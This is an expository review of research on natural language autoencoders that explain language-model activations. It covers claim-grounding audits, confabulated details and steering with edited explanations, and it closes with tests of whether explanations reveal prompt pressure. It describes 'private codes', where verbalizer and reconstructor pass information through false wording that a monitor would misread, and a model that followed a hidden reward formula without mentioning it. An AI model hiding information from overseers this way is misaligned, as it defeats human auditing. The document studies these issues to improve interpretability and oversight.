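Deleting a claim removes everything it conveys. Without the sentence "the text mentions a Korean historical figure named Jungjong", an explanation loses the name, but it also loses a hint that the text is about Korean history. Dingeto used a more precise test, which changes the name and keeps the rest. He scored reconstructions by the cosine between the rebuilt activation and the real one, rescaled so that 0 is the average for mismatched pairs and 1 is perfect. If $\tilde r(z)$ is the score of an explanation and $\tilde r(z_{\neg c})$ is its score after flipping claim $c$ to a false alternative, the effect of the claim is

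$$\Delta \tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

A claim is *grounded* if this difference exceeds a threshold. If an explanation scores 0.84 with "Jungjong" and 0.83 with another king's name, the difference is 0.01, so the name is not grounded at a threshold of 0.05. A grounded claim can still be false, because the test shows only that the reconstructor relies on the wording.

Dingeto applied the test to 1,517 specific claims in explanations from Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The explanations scored 0.84 on average, but only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 raised the share to 4.2%. The test requires very small edits. One language model that he tried using to make them often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made about seven times as many claims look grounded, so he switched to a model whose edits were valid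 99.3% of the time.

The figure of 2% is a lower bound, because the score reacts weakly even to content that the activation does contain. In a control where the activation was sure to encode a certain topic, the score picked out that topic only 28% of the time. If flips missed grounded claims equally often, the true share would be around

$$\frac{2.1\%}{0.28} = 7.5\%$$

This is only a rough guide, since the control concerned topics and the audit concerned details. Dingeto puts more weight on the contrast between topics and details. A linear probe recovered the gist of a text from one activation about three times as accurately as it recovered specific facts.

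Further rewrites support this. Paraphrasing an explanation preserved 89% of its score, while masking its content words preserved 4%. The reconstructor thus depends on the explanation's topic, and hardly at all on which king or chronicle it names. For this NLA, the main reason seems to be that the activation doesn't hold such details in a form that a simple reader can recover. The verbalizer supplies them anyway because it has learned to write explanations full of names and quotations.

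Dingeto tried two methods of training the verbalizer with a reward for grounded claims. Both raised the reward, but the verbalizer had mostly learned to merge and repackage its sentences, and his separate audit of individual claims found no improvement.

### Private codes

In real text it is hard to know exactly what an activation contains, so Dingeto trained small language models on stories that a program generated from a template. Each story first gives a character's name, a place and an object, and later an activity and an ending. Dingeto read the activation at a token after the object but before the activity. The program picks the activity and ending at random, so the activation cannot contain them. He trained NLAs on these activations in the usual way.

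In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later juggles and finds a bead. The NLA's explanation scored 0.94. The table lists the explanation's claims and how far the score fell when Dingeto flipped each one.

| Claim in the explanation | Truth | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| The character is Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| She is at the market | forest | 0.10 |
| She carries a mirror | compass | 0.11 |
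| She goes on to paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| She finds a shell | bead | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false claims and hardly at all on the one true claim. "Paint" had the largest effect, although the activation could not have held any information about the activity. The verbalizer was using the word to encode other information, which the reconstructor had learned to decode. Dingeto calls false wording like this a private code, and it appeared in all five of his standard training runs.

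A reconstructor that never trained with the verbalizer should be unable to decode a private code. Dingeto tested this by scoring the same explanations with an independently trained reconstructor. The share of grounded claims in the coded positions fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims stayed grounded. If the new reconstructor were just weaker, the true claims would have lost their grounding too, so the comparison shows that the code was specific to the original verbalizer and reconstructor.

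The models in this experiment were tiny, and their stories used a few dozen words. The evidence from larger models is mixed. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* summarizes Anurin's finding that one model's reconstructor could still use another model's explanations, but with a loss equivalent to 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Most of what passes between the two halves of an NLA is therefore probably plain English summary, and the rest is convention between them.

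### The right conversation and the wrong details

Even if an explanation contains no private code, it may not help an auditor tell which of two similar accounts is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tests this with the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each of nearly 100 real conversations, a language model wrote a short true account of one aspect, such as what the user asked for. It then wrote up to eight false versions by changing one or two claims, for example replacing "reality-shifting adventure" with "time-traveling adventure". Another language model had to pick the true account using only the NLA's explanation.

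A reader can sometimes spot the original among edited copies without any evidence. To correct for this, the study repeats the test with an explanation from a different conversation and measures how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the right explanation covers:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{wrong explanation}}}{1 - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{wrong explanation}}}$$

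Here the AUC is the share of rivals that the true account beats. For Qwen it was 0.615 with the right explanation and 0.563 with the wrong one, which gives

$$\frac{0.615 - 0.563}{1 - 0.563} \approx 12\%$$

For Gemma the gain was about 25%. A reader with the transcript gained nearly 100%, so the task was not too hard. When the rivals were true accounts of other conversations, the gain from Qwen's explanations rose to 73%. So the explanations conveyed which conversation the activation came from, but little about which version of its details was correct.

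This fits the training objective, which doesn't require an explanation to rule out a similar but false alternative. But part of the problem is the activation itself. A linear probe that read it directly gained only 17% on the edited accounts, so many of the details may be missing from it or hard to extract. The explanations were also only a few short paragraphs long, and they had to cover whichever aspect was tested.

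The study also tested whether private codes were responsible by using each NLA's reconstructor to compare explanations with the candidate accounts. Qwen's reconstructor did no better than Gemma's with Qwen's explanations. Gemma's reconstructor gained 12 percentage points more than Qwen's from Gemma's explanations, which suggests that the Gemma pair shares some private conventions. This advantage reversed when the study reworded the true accounts, and the reversal remains unexplained. Private codes can't be the main cause, since both NLAs did badly on details.

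### More useful and less accurate

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reran the NLA recipe on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. Confabulation rose with FVE on all three models, whereas Anthropic had found a flat rate on Claude. The paper's index, which combines unsupported claims and writing defects, had correlations with FVE between 0.78 and 0.96. These correlations partly reflect worse writing, which Anthropic also observed, but the share of unsupported or contradicted claims rose too. The studies used different target models and judges, so it is hard to say why their results differ.

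The same problem affects the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of their claims about the input were unsupported or contradicted. The explanations were still useful. A language model that saw only the explanation could answer questions about properties of the text, such as its topic, tense and language, with 79% to 86% accuracy, and could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

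One example suggests how both can be true. The source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's explanation offered "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but they convey that the text is stating someone's full name, and two have surnames that end much like the right one. The explanation is therefore informative about the kind of text but misleading about the name itself.

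Lek and colleagues also show that the usual score can fail to reward a true claim. Activations and reconstructions both have length 1 in their setup. If $\mu$ is the average of all the activations that an explanation $z$ is compatible with, the best achievable expected loss is

$$\min_{\lVert u \rVert = 1} \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - u \rVert^2 \mid z\big] = 2 - 2\lVert \mu \rVert$$

If an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down, the average is zero and the loss without an explanation is 2. A true explanation, "horizontal", rules out up and down, but left and right still average to zero, so the loss stays at 2 and the verbalizer gets no credit.

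Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and asks it to remove the noise using the explanation. If the noisy copy might point right or up, the explanation "horizontal" lets the reconstructor choose right, and the verbalizer earns a reward. In their tests, this kept explanations about as useful as before and reduced the share of unsupported claims from 78% to 61% on Gemma and from 84% to 72% on Qwen. Most claims were still unsupported, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward doesn't guarantee true ones either.

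### Training the target model instead

Since many details were missing from the activations, Dingeto tried putting them there. His method, RECAP, changes the training of the target model and leaves the NLA recipe alone. During training, small linear classifiers read the target's activations and predict chosen facts about the text, such as which words have recently appeared. Their error becomes part of the target's own loss:

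$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifiers}}$$

The weight $w$ sets how strongly training pushes the target to keep these facts readable. Dingeto measured the result with new probes trained afterwards, to make sure that the target and the classifiers had not simply adapted to each other.

In the story experiment, the new probes could read the chosen facts perfectly, and the target's language modelling was almost unaffected. New NLAs stated those facts correctly nearly every time, and no private codes appeared. The benefit was smaller on Pythia-160M, a small model pretrained on real text. Of the words that the NLA reported as being in the text, 44% were there, compared with 6% for an NLA on an ordinarily trained copy. For a probe that found as many of the words as the NLA did, the figure was about 80%, so the NLA reported only part of the information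 in the activation.

Dingeto therefore suggests using the NLA to generate claims and a probe to check them. He tested this against an adversary that replaces a true word in an explanation with whichever false word best preserves the reconstruction score. The adversary's substitutions avoided about 87% of the drop in score that a random false word would have caused. The probe still distinguished true words from false ones on the RECAP model, with an AUC of 0.95, but performed at chance on the ordinary model.

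The protection covers only content developers choose in advance, and the RECAP model had no advantage on words outside that list. Most of the benefit also disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the classifiers. An auditor looking for a hidden goal usually doesn't know which content to put on the list, and can't apply the method to a finished model without more training.

Dingeto's experiments test whether claims are true and whether content is decodable, but not whether the model uses that content. He writes that RECAP "certifies what an activation stores, not what the model uses". In his experiments, replacing the activation barely changed the model's behaviour. RECAP may even widen the gap between what is stored and what is used, because it rewards the target model for storing facts that the classifiers rely on, whether or not the model uses them for anything else.

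### What a high score is worth for one claim

Suppose the explanation containing "The user is Irish" scores 0.84. The score is for the whole text, so it is evidence for the broad subject, perhaps travel and family food. It is almost no evidence that the user is Irish, because the verbalizer could have got the nationality wrong without lowering the score.

The auditor can change only the word "Irish" to "Canadian" and run the reconstructor again. If the score stays the same, the test doesn't support the claim, but the claim may still be true because the test misses much of what activations contain. If the score falls, the reconstructor relies on the word, and the auditor still has to find out what information it takes from the word. If the score also falls with an independently trained reconstructor, a private code is unlikely.

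However, that second reconstructor would not catch the barmbrack error. The link between Ireland and barmbrack is public knowledge, so any reconstructor might learn to reconstruct the activation's information about barmbrack from the word "Irish". To separate nationality from barmbrack, the auditor needs activations from texts that contain only one of them, such as a Canadian user with a barmbrack and an Irish user without one, and a probe too simple to infer nationality from food.

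If the claim passes that test too, the auditor can reasonably conclude that the activation encodes the user's nationality. The reply about the visa may or may not depend on that information. The NLA's reconstructor stops at the layer under study, so its score can't measure what later layers do with the activation.

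## Does steering with an edited explanation show that the model uses what it says?

Researchers can test what later layers do with an activation by changing it and running the rest of the model. An NLA makes this easy because its reconstructor can turn an edited explanation into an edited activation. In the visa example, an auditor could change "Irish" to "Canadian" in the explanation, convert the change into a vector, add it to the activation and see whether the model's advice changes. A change in advice would be much better evidence of use than a reconstruction score, but it could have more than one cause.

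### Adding, removing and replacing content

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of the direction that separates one language from another inside a model, writes the steered activation as

$$h' = h + \alpha \, \Delta \, d$$

where $d$ is a direction of length 1, $\Delta$ is the average distance between the two languages along it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. At $\alpha = 1$, the activation moves as far as a typical change of language would move it.

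Ablation removes content. The same study does this by projecting out the direction:

$$h' = h - \big((h-\mu)^\top d\big)\, d$$

where $\mu$ is an average activation. If $d = (1, 0)$, $h = (5, 3)$ and $\mu = (2, 4)$, the result is $(2, 3)$. The first number moves to its average and the second stays the same. Elazar and colleagues' deletion of grammatical properties was also an ablation.

Adding content tests whether it can change a behaviour. To test whether the original behaviour depended on that content, an auditor has to remove it. For example, if an auditor adds "the user is an airline pilot" to the activation in the visa example, the model may start to explain the rules for flight crew. That would show that the model can use a user's occupation at that point, even though its original reply did not depend on it.

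Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run, so it removes the old content and adds new content in one step. Because the model produced the new activation itself, patching is less likely than steering to push the model into an unusual state. But two runs usually differ in many ways, and patching the whole activation transfers all of the differences.

### From an edited sentence to a vector

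Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use their NLA to steer with one specific change. The verbalizer writes an explanation $z$ of the activation $h$, and a researcher edits it to get $z^{*}$. The reconstructor converts both texts to activations, and the difference between them is the edit direction:

$$\Delta = AR(z^{*}) - AR(z)$$

They then rescale this difference and add it to the original activation at the same layer and token:

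$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha \, \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

A reconstruction loses part of the original activation. Much of that loss should be the same for two nearly identical texts, so taking a difference cancels it out. This method also preserves everything in $h$ that the explanation omits.

The strength $\alpha$ is the length of the added vector as a fraction of the activation's length. At $\alpha = 0.5$, adding a vector at right angles to the activation turns it by about 27 degrees and makes it 12% longer. This is a large change for one word, and the rescaling makes the added vector this long however small the original difference $\Delta$ was.

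### Rabbits and mice

The first test used a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally completes it with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's explanation at the line break, before the model had written the second line, mentioned a rabbit several times. This suggested that the model had planned its rhyme.

The researchers replaced every reference to the rabbit, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They added the resulting vector only at the line break. At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often. Steering succeeded in about half of attempts. Even at the best strengths, fewer than 80% of completions ended in either word, because some partly broke down into lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a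 cat".

Neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it". If the edit had changed the model's plan in an orderly way, we might expect the model to produce a rhyme that fits. Instead, the model broke the rhyme, so it looks more like the edit pushed it towards particular words.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried direct patching, replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited explanation. This had no effect on Opus 4.6. They suggest that the plan may matter most at a different layer, the plan may be spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction may be too imperfect. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the same patch consistently produced "mouse" when they used an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. This result favours the first explanation, although the two models also differ in other ways.

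The choice of layer also affects what a verbalizer can read. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added concepts to the activations of Qwen3-8B at layer 12. Their NLA was trained on layer 24, but it reported these concepts more reliably from layer 12 or 18 activations than from layer 24 activations. An auditor who edits only the layer the NLA was trained on may therefore be editing a layer where the content is weakly represented, or where the model has finished using it.

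### Rewards and penalties

In the second test, the system prompt contained a short formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without the formula but almost always gave an even one with it. The model never mentioned the reward in its answers, though the NLA's explanations did.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanations at the bracket that closes the formula, where the reward information was strong, to say that even numbers were penalized. They averaged the vectors from five explanations and added the result at that token only. The model produced more odd numbers than it did with a random vector. It still answered with a number every time, so the vector hadn't simply disrupted its ability to answer. The researchers repeated the procedure ten times with new explanations.

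The setup is fragile. Whether Opus 4.6 gives even numbers depends on the size of the reward, small details of the prompt and even rounding in the computation. The researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface. The result comes from one model in one artificial situation, so edits may not work as well on motives that matter to an auditor.

### What else the vector might do

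Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge a simple alternative explanation for the rhyme result. The edited explanation contains the word "mouse" many times, so the vector may make the model more likely to write "mouse" whatever it had planned. This objection applies much less to the reward edit, which changes "rewarded" to "penalized" but shifts the model's output from even numbers to odd ones. Later layers have to combine the new content with the rest of the task to get from a penalty on even numbers to an odd number.

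Šekrst and Geld raise a different objection, which the reward edit doesn't answer. They say the vector may work like a new instruction. If someone added "even numbers are penalized" to the prompt, the model would probably give more odd numbers, and adding the same content to an activation may have the same effect. The experiment would then show that the model responds to what the researchers inserted, but not that its earlier even answers depended on what the NLA had reported at that token.

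This is because the formula for $\Delta$ contains the two texts but not the activation $h$. The reconstructor would produce the same vector if a researcher had typed both texts without looking at any activation. An edit can therefore succeed even if the activation never contained the reported content, as long as later layers respond to the new content.

A researcher can get closer to an answer by writing a third text, $z^{0}$, which leaves out the claim and puts nothing in its place. The edit then splits into two parts:

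$$AR(z^{*}) - AR(z) = \underbrace{\big[AR(z^{0}) - AR(z)\big]}_{\text{removes the old claim}} + \underbrace{\big[AR(z^{*}) - AR(z^{0})\big]}_{\text{adds the new one}}$$

Adding only the first part tests for dependence. If the edit only removes "even numbers are rewarded" and the model then gives more odd numbers, a new instruction about penalties can't be the cause. The vector needs to keep its natural length in this test, because a longer one could overshoot "no reward" and represent a penalty.

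In the published experiment, removing the reward for even numbers and turning it into a penalty would look the same, because Opus 4.6 gives odd numbers anyway when there is no reward. A better test would have the user ask for any whole number. The model should then presumably give a mixture of odd and even numbers without the reward, and mostly odd numbers with a penalty on even ones.

### An edit with opposite predictions

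In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) ran a better-controlled test of single edits. He trained an NLA on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before answering and often writes "Wait" before checking a step. At the end of a paragraph of reasoning, the last part of the NLA's explanation predicts what comes next. Vitenko replaced that prediction with one of two fixed texts. The "doubt" text predicted a sentence such as "Wait, let me double-check that", and the "continue" text predicted the next step of the derivation.

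He added each vector once, at a low strength of 0.25, and counted how often the next paragraph began with an expression of doubt. He tested 200 places where the model had originally carried on and 200 where it had written "Wait".

| Share of next paragraphs that began with doubt | No vector | Random vector of equal length | Continue edit | Doubt edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places where the model had carried on | 8.8% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 35.1% |
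| Places where it had written "Wait" | 96.5% | 94.1% | 74.2% | 96.7% |

Each edit moved the model toward what its text described, and the random vector did little. General disruption is an unlikely cause, because the two edits were predicted to have opposite effects. The steering strength also had to be low, because at higher strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt.

However, the doubt text contains "Wait", one of the words Vitenko counted as doubt, so this result is closer to the "mouse" case than to the "penalized" one. He also concedes that he didn't try hand-written texts written without the verbalizer's output, so the test doesn't show that the explanations were needed.

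There is some reason to doubt the accuracy of Vitenko's explanations. His NLA reached an FVE of 0.63 on ordinary text but only 0.30 on reasoning, and the explanation he prints as an example quotes a sentence that the model never wrote. The edits still worked, so successful steering with one edited claim is no evidence for the other claims in the same explanation.

### Activations that the model would never produce

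A model's later layers have learned to process the activations that earlier layers produce. If an added vector pushes an activation far outside its usual range, the reply may change for reasons unrelated to the vector's meaning.

Automatic scoring can miss this. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steers models between conflicting instructions from the system prompt and the user. At high strength, one reply passed the automatic check for following the system prompt even though its meaning was distorted. When Vitenko averaged his continue edits into one vector and added it repeatedly at full strength, the model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at competition problems. If doubt were measured by counting English expressions of it, some of these switches would look like a drop in doubt.

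A steady rise in the intended behaviour across several steering strengths, while the text stays normal, is better evidence than one success at a strength chosen afterwards. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) steered a small Qwen model towards simply acknowledging what a user had said, in cases where the user didn't want feedback. The share of suitable replies rose from 0.65 without steering to 0.82 at half strength and 0.98 at full strength. At one and a half times full strength the replies became incoherent, and the study, which had set up a filter for very short or repetitive replies, excluded them.

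Researchers can also compare how far an intervention moves the activations with how much the activations vary naturally. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found that all their interventions stayed within the natural variation between trials. The changes were about as large at a control token where the interventions had no effect, so size alone can't explain the effects they found elsewhere.

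### Dormant pathways

A patch can change a model's output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that has three hidden units and simply copies its input. For an input $x$, the hidden values are $(x, 0, x)$ and the output is

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero, so the output depends on the input only through the third.

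Say the input is 1, and a researcher patches in values from a run with input 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes

$$0 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 1 = 5$$

The network now behaves as if its input were 5, even though the unit that normally carries the input still holds 1. The patch switched on a normally silent unit using information from a unit that has no effect. The researcher could easily conclude that the network stores its input in this direction.

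Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model is given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives someone some milk, and it has to name Mary as the recipient. The researchers trained a direction in one MLP layer to make the model answer John instead. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for Mary by 46.7% on average, while patching the entire layer increased it by 8%. When they left out the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

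Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that the third unit of the toy network, which everybody agrees is the right answer, also fails the test. If a researcher keeps only the part of that unit's direction that the output weights don't cancel, the patch in the example above gives 1.8 instead of 5, so 80% of the effect disappears. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the patch changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that requiring a changed answer is too strict, since several components normally contribute to the answer and one of them may shift the odds without changing it.

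Wu and colleagues seem right that the test raises false alarms. They would also count a real case of this kind as a discovery about the network's structure, and for some purposes it may be one. But an auditor wants to know why the model gave a particular reply, and a pathway that was inactive during the original run can't be the reason.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain more generally how part of an activation can have more effect than the whole. They prove that if a researcher splits an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts approximately add up:

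$$\text{effect of the part} + \text{effect of the rest} \approx \text{effect of the whole}$$

In one of their tests, a small Qwen model judged film reviews, and patching a single learned direction moved its answer three times as far as patching the whole activation. The rest of the activation must therefore push the answer in the opposite direction, by about twice the whole activation's effect. Most such excesses disappeared when the researchers trained the direction to match the effect the network itself produces, instead of rewarding it for a larger effect.

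This problem should affect NLA edits less, because the reconstructor is rewarded for matching activations and not for changing the model's output. The edits also act on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer false successes than inside an MLP layer. But the researcher chooses the edit's strength, often by looking for an effect, and a large enough vector may activate something that is normally inactive. To check for this, the researcher can compare the edit with a patch that inserts the whole activation from a run with a suitably changed prompt. If the edit changes the reply more than the patch does, it is having an effect that the model's own activation wouldn't have.

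### Dependence that an ablation misses

The opposite error is to remove some content, see no change, and conclude that the model doesn't use it. Makelov and colleagues cite earlier work on backup components, which are nearly inactive in a normal run and take over when a researcher disables another component.

Kumaran and colleagues give a clear example of good controls and misleading null results. They gave Gemma 3 27B trivia questions and then asked how confident it was in its answers. They suspected that the model computes its confidence at the line break right after the answer, before it reads any request for a rating.

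Steering at the line break raised or lowered the model's stated confidence, but steering at the next token had no effect. When the researchers replaced the activations of the answer itself with averages, the model's confidence collapsed. Restoring the original activation at the line break alone brought part of it back. Replacing the line-break activation with an average partly disrupted the confidence ratings, so the ratings also depended on that activation.

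These experiments don't rule out that the line break simply encodes the answer, so Kumaran and colleagues swapped line-break activations between questions. When they replaced the activation in a high-confidence trial with one from a low-confidence trial, the stated confidence fell. Using an activation from another high-confidence trial had no comparable effect. Both kinds of swap bring in an activation from a different question and answer, so comparing them isolates the effect of confidence.

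A probe could also decode confidence from the token after the line break, where steering had no effect. A verbalizer run on that token might correctly report the model's confidence, even though changing that confidence there makes no difference.

In Magistral, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, averaging out the line-break activation had little effect because the reasoning text held confidence information at many other tokens. Similarly, blocking the final token's attention to the line break in Gemma had no effect with a long prompt, where the information can travel through more than a hundred tokens in between. With a short prompt, it changed the first token of the rating in about 21% of trials, against about 10% for a control. An auditor who had tested only the long prompt might have wrongly concluded that the model ignores the line break.

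*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a null result that is harder to interpret. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b moves through a grid drawn in text to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers used the activations at the last 12 tokens of its reasoning to predict how decided it was about its next move, with a correlation of 0.77. Predictions from the length of the reasoning alone had a correlation of 0.64.

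Steering those activations towards a particular move succeeded in 3.6% of cases, as often as a random vector of the same length. Swapping in a few dimensions from a run with a different move never produced the intended change, while swapping in all 12 activations did so in 20.8% of cases. Adding a single sentence in favour of the model's second choice was far more effective, changing its decision in 62.5% of cases when it was almost certain and in every case when it was less than 70% sure.

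Okcu and colleagues rightly don't conclude that the model ignores this information. They successfully predicted how decided the model was, but they tried to steer which move it chose, and an activation may encode the first much better than the second. They also had no direction known to work in this model, so they couldn't check whether their method could steer it. Even changing all 12 activations together redirected only a fifth of decisions, so much of the information about the move probably lies elsewhere.

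### Testing one claim

An auditor who wants to test "The user is Irish" in the visa example could proceed as follows.

1. Write down the layer, the token and the behaviour before starting. Here the behaviour is the visa advice, which can suit an Irish traveller or a Canadian one, or can say that the answer depends on the passport.
2. Change the clues in the message from Irish to Canadian and check that the advice changes. If it doesn't, there is nothing to explain at the level of activations.
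3. Patch the whole activation from the Canadian message into the Irish run, at the chosen layer and token. This gives a rough ceiling for what an edit there should achieve.
4. Change only "Irish" to "Canadian" in the explanation, and build the vector from several explanations. In a separate version, delete "Irish" without replacing it.
5. Choose the strength on other messages, and keep the change within the natural variation between activations. Use a simple probe to check that the edit has changed the nationality encoded in the activation.
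6. Run the controls at the same strength. These include a random vector, an edit to a related claim, the deletion in a message where it should do nothing, and a vector from two hand-written sentences.
7. Sample many replies for each condition, and have someone who doesn't know the condition sort them.

The figures below are invented, to illustrate how an auditor might read the results. Each row describes 100 replies.

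| Condition | Irish advice | Canadian advice | Depends on passport | Garbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 90 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Canadian clues in the message | 3 | 85 | 12 | 0 |
| Whole activation from the Canadian message | 45 | 40 | 15 | 0 |
| "Irish" changed to "Canadian" | 52 | 33 | 14 | 1 |
| "Irish" deleted | 58 | 3 | 38 | 1 |
| "Irish" deleted, in the Canadian message | 2 | 84 | 14 | 0 |
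| "Barmbrack" changed to "sponge cake" | 87 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Random vector | 88 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Two hand-written sentences | 54 | 31 | 14 | 1 |

The most informative row is the one where the auditor deleted "Irish". It adds no new nationality, yet replies that depend on the passport rise from 8 to 38. The standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.38 \times 0.62}{100} + \frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{100}} \approx 0.056$$

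or about 6 replies, so a rise of 30 is very unlikely to be chance. The same deletion leaves the Canadian message almost unchanged, which suggests that the vector doesn't just make the model cautious about nationality in general.

The barmbrack row addresses a problem from the reconstruction tests, that the reconstructor may have learned to rebuild the fruit loaf from the word "Irish". If the deletion worked by removing the loaf, editing the loaf directly should also have changed the advice. It didn't, but the auditor would need a second probe to confirm that this edit changed what the activation encoded about the loaf.

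With these results, the auditor could say that the advice in this conversation depended partly on the user's nationality, as encoded at this layer and token. "Partly" is necessary because even with the whole Canadian activation, 45 replies still gave Irish advice. The model probably also reads the nationality from other tokens.

Other results would be weaker evidence. If changing "Irish" to "Canadian" worked but deleting "Irish" did nothing, the auditor would know only that the model can be pushed towards Canadian advice. The original reply might not have depended on nationality at this layer and token, or a backup might have supplied it. If substituting the whole activation from the Canadian message also had no effect, the auditor would learn very little about the claim from the test and should try an earlier layer or another token.

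The hand-written sentences worked about as well as the edited explanation. The conclusion about the model still holds, but less of the result can be credited to the verbalizer, because an auditor who had guessed "Irish" from the barmbrack could have run the same test and got the same result.

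## Can a verbalizer say what changed the model's answer?

Testing whether one visa reply depended on "The user is Irish" took nine conditions and 900 replies. An auditor would avoid most of that work if the verbalizer could report the dependence directly.

Suppose a model must choose one of four answers to a survey question, and the prompt adds that most people chose C. The model chooses C. A verbalizer might report that the prompt favours C, that the model is about to answer C, or that the model would have answered A if the prompt hadn't mentioned other people. An auditor can already learn the first two from the transcript. Only the third is a claim about use, because it implies that mentioning other people changed the answer, and the auditor can't learn that from the transcript.

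### Pressure, answers and effects

Sood (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed*, tested two of the NLAs that Anthropic released, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model. Sood asked each model every question twice, once plainly and once with pressure towards one of the options. If $a$ is the answer without pressure, $a'$ the answer with it and $p$ the option that the pressure favours, a trial counts as *swayed* when

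$$a' \neq a \quad \text{and} \quad a' = p$$

The NLA received one activation from the run with pressure, at the last token before the model began to answer.

Most of the questions came from international opinion surveys. Sood left out questions with a correct answer, because a model that changes its answer to one of those may only be correcting a mistake. The pressure was a short biography of a user who prefers a certain option, a sentence saying that most people chose it, or four example questions whose answers were all the same letter. Depending on its form, the pressure swayed the Qwen model in 12% to 23% of trials and the Gemma model in 6% to 9%.

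Sood then trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in the explanations and tested it on questions left out of training. Its performance is reported as AUROC, also called AUC, which is the share of pairs of one swayed and one unswayed trial in which the swayed trial scores higher. If two swayed trials score 0.7 and 0.4 and two unswayed trials score 0.5 and 0.2, the swayed trial scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5.

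| What the classifier predicted from the explanation | AUROC on survey questions |
|---|---|
| The model's answer | at least 0.98 |
| The direction of the pressure | 0.81 to 0.92 |
| Whether the pressure changed the answer | 0.58 to 0.60 |

The classifier almost always predicted the model's answer correctly from the explanations, but it did little better than chance at predicting whether the pressure had worked. Even that small success may not reflect any information about causes. Swayed trials always end in the favoured option, so the answer alone helps identify them. A classifier given only the answer scored 0.62 with the biographies and 0.58 with the sentence about most people, while the classifier given the explanations scored 0.60 and 0.58.

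The activations contained more information than the explanations did. A linear probe reached 0.68 with the biographies and 0.86 with the sentence about most people, where a probe limited to one dimension reached 0.77. Sood trained the probe for this question, so we should expect it to beat a general description, but its success shows that the verbalizer's input held usable evidence.

The probe may have picked up a sign that the model had no firm preference, which would make it easier to sway, rather than a record of the pressure's effect. During the run with pressure, the model never saw the question without it, so it had no earlier answer to compare with. An NLA could describe such an activation perfectly without telling the auditor what the pressure did.

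Sood got much higher scores, 0.83 to 0.92, on a second dataset, in which a user states an opinion about a claim and then asks the model about it. These scores are suspect because the dataset's 10,000 prompts cover only 32 claims, so trials have similar wording even when the classifier hasn't seen the claim before. The opinions also swayed both models in 47% of trials, which gave the classifier many more swayed examples to learn from. If the model can only agree or disagree, the classifier might also score well just by finding the answer in the explanation, because a model that agrees with most claims on its own will rarely disagree unless the user has swayed it.

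### A sentence for the reconstructor

Sood suspects that explanations leave out the effect of the user's opinion because mentioning it doesn't improve reconstruction, so training never rewarded it. To test this, Sood added a sentence to the end of 200 explanations for each NLA, stating either that the user's opinion had swayed the model or that the model had reached its own conclusion. True sentences gave no better reconstructions than false ones, and both gave worse reconstructions than an unrelated sentence of similar length.

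The result fits Sood's suspicion, but it has another possible explanation. The reconstructor learned from explanations that the verbalizer wrote. If those explanations never contained such sentences, the reconstructor could not have learned what they imply about an activation. A reconstructor trained differently might use them well.

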